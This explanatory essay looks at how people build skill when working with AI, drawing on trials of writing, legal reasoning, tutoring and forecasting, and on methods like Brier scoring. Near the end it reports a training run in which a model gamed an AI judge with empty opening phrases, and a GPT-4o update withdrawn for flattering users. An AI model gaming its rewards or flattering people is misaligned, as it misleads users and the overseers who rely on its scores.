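Some trials have found that people learn more when they practise with AI. In *Learning Not Cheating* (2025), Benjamin Lira and colleagues had people practise writing cover letters, either alone or with an AI writing tool. Everyone then wrote a letter without the tool. Those who had practised with AI worked less but improved more. In another experiment, people who only looked at an AI-written letter did about as well as those who had practised with the tool.

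This is hard to explain if effort is what produces learning, but easier if good examples can replace some of that effort. A cover letter improved by AI shows learners how to open their own letter and how to connect past jobs with the new one, so studying it resembles studying a worked example. The answer to a fraction problem gives them much less to imitate. Trio code could also have served as an example, but the programmers who pasted it in did not need to read it.

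Differences between the comparison groups may explain the rest of the contrast. Liu's participants without AI saw a correction after every wrong answer. A person who practises cover letters alone gets no feedback and may keep writing the same dull opening. AI could be worse than practice with feedback and still better than practice without it. Since much knowledge work offers no quick feedback, practising cover letters may be closer to what many professionals do.

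Cover letters are also an unusually convenient case, because they follow a formula that one good example can convey. Learning which argument to make in a new legal dispute would be harder from a single example. Shen and Tamkin also cite experiments by Wu and colleagues in which AI improved people's writing on tasks such as performance reviews and welcoming emails, but the improvement did not carry over to the next task they did alone.

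Nick Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota studied AI's effect on legal reasoning, which is less formulaic than writing a cover letter. Their randomised trial, described on the blog Midwest Frontier AI, involved about 100 second- and third-year law students. Minnesota Law Magazine's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* (2026) recommends AI for well-defined tasks where lawyers can judge the output themselves, and warns that it may do harm when it replaces careful reasoning. It also cautions that the trial's tasks were more structured than much real legal work, and leaves open how sustained use affects long-term learning. In the American Arbitration Association's interview *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz argues that lawyers' training in adversarial questioning is the skill they need to get the most out of AI. That would give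 an advantage to people who already have the training.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied call-centre workers who had an AI assistant while they chatted with customers. Yao notes that during outages of the assistant, the workers still handled chats faster than they had before they used it, so they seem to have learned something from it. Customer chats, like cover letters, often call for good phrases that people can remember and reuse.

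### Can someone review work they have never done?

*The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that people have developed the judgement senior roles require by doing the routine work that AI takes over. If juniors no longer do that work, senior professionals will eventually lack that judgement. The article raises this as an objection to the common expectation that professionals will keep the job of checking what AI produces. Brookings has published a similar argument that AI removes the conditions for building expertise for a whole generation.

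The trials offer some support. The largest gap in Shen and Tamkin's trial was in finding bugs, which someone supervising an AI programmer has to do. Reviewing is also difficult for experienced people. Yao cites research in which both novice doctors and experienced radiologists made more wrong diagnoses with incorrect AI advice than with no advice. Another study found that doctors thought less critically when the system agreed with them.

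Better AI could make this problem both smaller and harder to notice. Suppose a lawyer reviews 20 AI drafts a month and catches half of those with serious faults. If one draft in five is faulty, the lawyer sees four faulty drafts a month and misses two. If only one in a hundred is faulty, the lawyer sees one about every five months and misses one about every ten. The clients are much better off, but the lawyer is no more skilled and now gets very little practice at recognising faulty drafts.

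Still, people can learn to judge things they don't make, provided they judge many cases and find out when they were wrong. Livestock judges, for example, are on James Shanteau's list of real experts. A junior lawyer could learn to review AI drafts this way if somebody planted mistakes in some of them and afterwards showed which ones the junior had missed. Ordinary review doesn't provide this feedback, because a reviewer who overlooks a bad claim may not hear about it until years later in court, if at all.

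Others reply that some skills are no longer worth having. Shen and Tamkin partly agree, since they left code writing out of their quiz and expect remembering the exact form of commands to matter less than designing systems. Few people regret that accountants have stopped adding long columns by hand. Yao says the loss of routine skills would look harmless if AI were always available and reliable.

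Liu and colleagues answer that one skill can be a step towards another. A calculator can handle fractions, but a student who never understood them will struggle with algebra. Only some skills work this way, and it's hard to tell in advance which ones. People can learn to drive without knowing how to shoe a horse, but lawyers may well learn to notice a missing clause by reading many contracts line by line.

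Whether people still need to be able to review the work depends largely on what else can check it. Mathematicians could believe the proof of the Riemann hypothesis before any of them understood it, because a proof checker had verified every line. Nothing comparable can decide whether a patent claim is too narrow or whether the tax rules belong with payments. For such questions, people can only ask another person, or another AI system whose verdicts they can't reliably check, so the reviewer's skill matters most where it is hardest to acquire.

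### How much of the research can show cause and effect?

Liu and colleagues describe the earlier evidence of deskilling as largely correlational or limited to small samples. Even in the randomised trials, participants often chose for themselves whether to ask the AI for answers or for hints or explanations, so the comparison between those uses isn't random. Bastani's experiment is an exception because it tested two chatbots that gave different kinds of help. The one that gave hints avoided a loss in the exam but brought no reported gain, so a teacher can't assume that a chatbot will improve learning just because it gives hints instead of answers.

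## How can people supply the feedback their work lacks?

The engineer at the online shop has to wait for a second country's tax rules to test the design. In the meantime, the engineer can write down predictions about the program, practise on old projects with known results, show the plan to a senior colleague, or ask an AI system to criticise it.

| Substitute | What it checks | How soon | What it misses |
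|---|---|---|---|
| Scored predictions | Whether events happened about as often as the person expected | Days to months | Anything without a clear yes or no, and what another choice would have led to |
| Past cases | A judgement against the known result or experts' reasons | Minutes | Whatever the records leave out, and how the present differs |
| A colleague's review | The work against the colleague's experience | Hours to days | Mistakes that the colleague would also make |
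| An AI system's comments | The work against patterns in what the system has learned | Seconds | Local facts nobody told it, and mistakes common in its training |

### Predictions with scores

Nobody can mark the prediction that a new design "should be easier to maintain". But if the engineer gives a 70 per cent chance that changing one tax rate will take fewer than five files, the next such change will settle the matter. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures how far such predictions were from what happened. Let f be the probability that the forecaster gave an event, and let o be 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. The score adds the squared errors for both possible outcomes:

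Brier score = (f − o)² + ((1 − f) − (1 − o))² = 2(f − o)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. Suppose the engineer makes three predictions:

| Prediction | Probability | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new payment page will be ready by 30 June | 90% | It was | 2 × (0.9 − 1)² = 0.02 |
| Changing one tax rate will take fewer than five files | 70% | It took eleven | 2 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.98 |
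| A customer will ask to pay in a second currency this year | 20% | Nobody did | 2 × (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08 |

The average is 0.36. Someone who answered 50 per cent every time would score 0.5.

Forecasters can't improve their expected score by sounding more certain than they are. If the engineer believes the chance is 70 per cent, the expected score for a forecast of f is 2[0.7(1 − f)² + 0.3f²]. This reaches its best (lowest) value, 0.42, at f = 0.7. A forecast of 100 per cent would raise it to 0.60.

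A record of just 20 predictions can reveal overconfidence. People who say they are 90 per cent sure are typically right about 70 per cent of the time, which is 14 out of 20. If each prediction really had a 90 per cent chance of being right, and none depended on another, a score of 14 or lower would occur only about once in a hundred sets of 20. An architecture firm that makes only four bids a year can easily make 20 predictions about costs, delays and clients' requests.

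The largest test of this kind of practice was a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence agencies' research arm began in 2011. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped to lead the winning team. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe its first two years, when volunteers forecast 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The team randomly assigned most of them to work alone or in groups, with or without about 45 minutes of training in probability. These were the average Brier scores in the second year, for questions that stayed open at least a month:

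| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| "Superforecasters" | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The superforecasters were the 60 best performers from the first year, whom the researchers put in teams of 12. Their lead reflects both their existing ability and whatever they gained from working together, so it doesn't show how much an average forecaster would gain from joining such a team. But their first-year success probably wasn't just luck, because they didn't fall back in the second year.

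*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that training that took less than an hour improved forecasters' accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent over four years. Trained forecasters were most accurate when they reported using comparison classes, or starting from how often similar things have happened. If 6 of a company's last 20 software projects finished on time, a manager using this method would start by putting the next project's chance of finishing on time near 30 per cent, however good the plan looks.

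How much forecasters learned from the scores themselves is less clear. They could all see their own scores on leader boards, so the tournament had no comparison group without feedback. Chang and colleagues found that people who returned for another year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. Forecasters who made more predictions per question did better, but each update also let them use newer information. The results therefore support combining instruction with scored practice more than keeping score alone.

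The participants weren't typical employees either. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that they were above average in intelligence and political knowledge. The questions stayed open for only 102 days on average, so the tournament doesn't contradict Tetlock's earlier finding that experts forecast the distant future badly.

### Old cases with the ending hidden

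People can get feedback sooner by practicing on past cases, whose outcomes are already known. An architect could take 40 old bids, cover up the results, and estimate each one's chance of winning. This would provide as many results in a day or two as the firm's own bidding provides in ten years. The architect should write down each estimate before checking the result, because people who already know an outcome tend to think they would have predicted it.

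The choice of cases matters in fields where the same idea takes many forms. Commoncog's advice to study many detailed cases draws on cognitive flexibility theory, which the educational psychologist Rand Spiro and his colleagues developed in the 1980s. They argued that people who learn a complicated subject through one principle or analogy will later force new cases to fit it. In their view, learners should return to the same cases from different angles. A learner might study a failed shop opening first as a pricing problem and later as a staffing problem, then compare it with a successful opening that had the same prices. In a 1995 experiment, Michael Jacobson and Spiro found that students who explored cases this way applied their knowledge to new problems better than students who had drilled the material, though the students who drilled remembered more facts.

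When nobody knows which choice was right, learners can compare their reasoning with that of experts. Neil Hintze, a New York fire chief, devised a way to do this without the experts present, and Gary Klein later developed it into ShadowBox training. Trainees read a realistic scenario that stops at several decision points. At each one they rank a few options, such as what to do next or what to watch, and write down their reasons. They then see how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why, and note what the experts noticed that they missed.

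In *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (2016), Klein and Borders tested the method on US Marines. The four scenarios dealt with civilians abroad, including one in which Marines had accidentally shot three children in a peaceful crowd. The 29 Marines who saw the experts' answers picked the experts' top choice 46 per cent of the time in their first scenario and 59 per cent in their last. Another 31 did the same scenarios without seeing those answers and ended at 44 per cent (d = 0.63). Each scenario had three or four decisions, so the final gap was about half a decision per scenario. All the Marines with feedback were at one base, while the others came from two, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

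The way the panel was chosen is a bigger problem. Klein and Borders began with eight experts and excluded five because their answers didn't fit the training's approach of seeking civilians' trust. There was a reason to exclude them, since they had long combat experience but little experience of cooperating with civilians. Even so, the result shows that Marines learned to answer more like three selected people. Klein and Borders say it is uncertain whether closer agreement with the experts improves performance on the job.

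Doctors in Scotland have tried a variation with videos of experienced colleagues treating patients. The video stops at key moments so that a small group can discuss what to do and sometimes practise a procedure on a model. Tallentire, Dick and colleagues (2026) report in *Into the light* that trainees found this less stressful than acting out an emergency, and that they criticised a recorded expert more freely than they would a colleague in the room. The evidence is mostly comments from learners and teachers, which reveal little about skill because people often misjudge how much they have learned.

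Simulators can also show the consequences of a choice and let the learner go back and make a different one. They only include the consequences their makers thought of, so a pilot can practise an engine failure but not a fault that nobody foresaw. Computers can coach people during such practice. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* reviews three randomised trials with 281 medical students who had never operated. In one trial, students performed better with an AI tutor than with a human one, and in another there was no significant difference. Surgical practice suits such coaching because its basic movements have fairly clear standards.

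### Learning from a better colleague

A senior programmer who reviews the engineer's plan might write that tax rules and payment code should be in separate parts of the program, because governments prompt changes to the first and banks prompt changes to the second. Automated tests can't supply that comment. The engineer learns from it what to fix, and also learns to ask who will want each part to change, a question that can be used on the next design.

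Working beside an expert teaches things that reviews leave out. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) argue that a finished product preserves only a trace of the work behind it and omits the failed attempts and the growing sense of which moves are promising. An apprentice sees some of those failures and can ask why the expert abandoned an idea that had looked good. But apprenticeship takes much of an expert's time. Coaching a schoolteacher costs $4,800 or more a year, by one estimate.

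Experts also disagree, as they did about Simula's four systems and about patches that software projects had already merged. Even a high rate of agreement can be misleading, because two reviewers who reject most work will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The committees at the AI conference NeurIPS agreed on about three quarters of papers. If each accepted a quarter of them, they would agree by chance on 62.5 per cent (0.25² + 0.75²). The committees were therefore only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement (kappa = (0.75 − 0.625) / 0.375 = 0.33).

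One reviewer's acceptance or rejection is therefore weak evidence for a learner. The reviewer's reasons are more useful because the learner can often test them, as the engineer could by changing a tax rate in a copy of the program.

### AI tutors in three kinds of trial

An AI tutor can comment on every attempt at almost no cost. At Harvard, Gregory Kestin and colleagues gave 194 physics students one lesson with an AI tutor and another in a class with active teaching. Students learned roughly twice as much with the AI, judging by a test straight after each lesson. Kelly Miller, one of the researchers, found the result shocking because the course was already very well taught, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024). The tests didn't measure what students remembered later, and the researchers had built the tutor specially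 for a course whose questions have known answers.

Another approach is to help human tutors. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) studied 783 tutors who taught mathematics by text chat to 1,013 American schoolchildren. Half of the tutors, chosen at random, had a button that suggested ways to respond to a pupil's mistake. Their pupils passed the short test at the end of a session 66 per cent of the time, and the other tutors' pupils 62 per cent. Among pupils of the lowest-rated tutors, the pass rate was 65 per cent with the button and 56 per cent without it.

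Pupils showed no significant gain on end-of-year tests, but the trial lasted only about two months and most pupils switched between tutors with and without the tool. Wang and colleagues also didn't take the tool away to see whether the tutors themselves had learned anything.

In a British trial with 165 students at five secondary schools, expert tutors checked every message an AI tutor drafted before it was sent. They approved 76.4 per cent with at most a tiny edit, and *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that students did at least as well as with human tutors alone. The experts could rewrite the rest, so the result doesn't show how the AI would have done unsupervised.

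In the longest trial, students decided when to ask an AI tutor for help. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. They randomly chose one or two grades in each school to use Khan Academy's practice website and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in daily sessions for students who were behind in mathematics. The other grades had their usual extra lessons, often with other practice software. Khanmigo offered hints and questions but not answers.

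Those grades gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan prefers 0.14, the estimated effect of taking part for a full year. Khan founded Khan Academy, but the figure comes from the paper. More importantly, both estimates resemble what earlier research found for Khan Academy without AI.

Nearly every pupil tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil sent it a message in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Of the messages, 14.5 per cent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, and the rest were mostly one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts. The trial therefore shows little about how well Khanmigo corrects mistakes, because pupils didn't bring most of their mistakes to it. To ask for help, learners have to notice that they are confused and say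 what confuses them, which may be hardest for those who know least.

Other results suggest that it matters how a tutor fits into practice. Knowledge at Wharton describes a trial in which two groups of students used the same AI tutor and differed only in how their practice problems were chosen. Students whose problems were personalised scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam. In a trial of AI tutoring for GCSE science exams, which English pupils take at about 16, the AI group finished 0.33 standard deviations ahead of pupils who revised as usual. But *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports that 33 per cent of the comparison group and 28 per cent of the AI group never took the final test, so the groups may no longer have been comparable.

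### Why an AI critic's verdict is an opinion

All these trials concern school or university subjects with known answers. An AI system can tell a pupil with certainty that 3(x + 4) is not 3x + 4. If the engineer asks the same system whether the tax rules belong with payments, it may give a fluent and sensible answer. It can compare the plan with the many designs and arguments in its training data, as an experienced colleague compares it with past projects. But it has no more information about the next two years than the engineer has, so its answer is still an opinion about the outcome, which will be the number of hours somebody spends on the next change.

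An AI's opinion can be useful, especially to someone with no senior colleague to ask. The engineer can test it by having the AI predict how many files each of several likely changes will affect, then later scoring those predictions the same way as a person's. A critic, whether a person or an AI, deserves more trust on such questions if its earlier predictions were accurate.

Asking the same AI ten times is no substitute for a record. If each critic's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two critics have correlation ρ, the average of n opinions has an error variance of

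σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If ten critics' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), averaging their judgments shrinks the typical error to 32 per cent of a single critic's. If ρ is 0.8, it only shrinks to 91 per cent. Ten copies of one model are likely to make similar mistakes because they learned from the same data. Ten colleagues who trained at the same firm would have the same problem to a lesser degree.

### How developers train AI without a right answer

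AI developers have the same problem as the engineer when they want a model to write better essays or give better advice, because no proof checker can score the attempts. One solution is a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. For a question about chest pain, a doctor writing the rubric might assign ten points to telling the person to call an ambulance and three to asking how long the pain has lasted. A second AI model then checks each answer against the rubric.

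Another solution is a learned judge, or reward model. People compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer, and developers train the judge to assign scores, r, that predict those choices:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores one point more than B, the judge predicts that people will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. The judge learns what people prefer, whatever their reasons, so if they tend to choose longer or more flattering answers, it gives those answers higher scores.

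Automatic judges are often useful but make many mistakes. Wang and colleagues trained small models to label the tutors' chat messages and compared the labels with ones that people had checked. The models' F1 score, which combines the share of their labels that are right with the share of cases they find, was 0.89 for recognising when a tutor had asked for an explanation but 0.65 for recognising when a tutor had confirmed a correct answer. At 0.65, a model might miss about a third of the cases and be wrong about a third of those it labels. Judging whether an essay is good is harder, and OpenAI's search for inadequate coding tests showed that newer models also struggle with harder questions.

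Training makes a judge's mistakes more serious, because a model that tries many answers will find the ones that the judge wrongly rewards. In 2025 Yulai Zhao and colleagues described a training run in which a model stopped solving problems and produced only short opening phrases, such as a promise to work step by step, because the AI judge accepted them as correct answers. The judge did this even though it had the right answers for comparison, which a judge of essays would not have.

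A model can also learn to please human judges. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much. OpenAI later explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which had weakened other signals that limited flattery.

### Learning the measure instead of the skill

Any proxy becomes less reliable when people or models try to do well on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. Luck alone causes part of this. Suppose a judge's score is an essay's true quality plus an error, and that quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of the same width. If someone writes ten essays and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be, on average, 2.2 standard deviations of quality above the mean, but the essay's true quality will be only 1.1 above. With a thousand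 essays, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3, so half of the apparent gain is still error.

A score becomes a worse guide to quality when writers can deliberately raise it without improving the essay. Suppose an hour of research adds one point to both an essay's quality and its score, while an hour of adding impressive phrases adds two points to the score and nothing to the quality. A writer who cares only about the score will spend every hour on phrases. The essays will get worse as the scores rise, even if the score was a good guide to quality before anyone aimed at it.

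This can happen without dishonesty. A Marine in ShadowBox training might notice that the experts usually favour the option that builds trust, and choose it every time without assessing the situation. A forecaster can lower their average Brier score by answering only easy questions. Mellers and colleagues accounted for differences in difficulty by comparing people's scores on the same question.

Developers of AI tutors can make the same mistake. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) describes a change that made Khanmigo give away final answers 85.5 per cent less often. That is probably an improvement, since unrestricted answers can harm learning. But a tutor that pupils ignore also gives away no answers, so this measure can look excellent even when few pupils get any help.

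AI assistance also makes it harder for teachers and employers to judge people's skill by their finished work, as they have long done. Richardson and colleagues therefore propose audits that examine the process as well as the product. A teacher might ask for early drafts, for example, but students who know that drafts earn marks can have an AI write those too.

The best protection against learning only to score well is a second check that the learner hasn't practised on. A ShadowBox instructor could add a scenario in which trusting a stranger would be a mistake, and a teacher could ask a student to defend an essay aloud. If the usual score keeps rising while results on the second check stay the same, the learner is probably getting better at the measure and not at the work.
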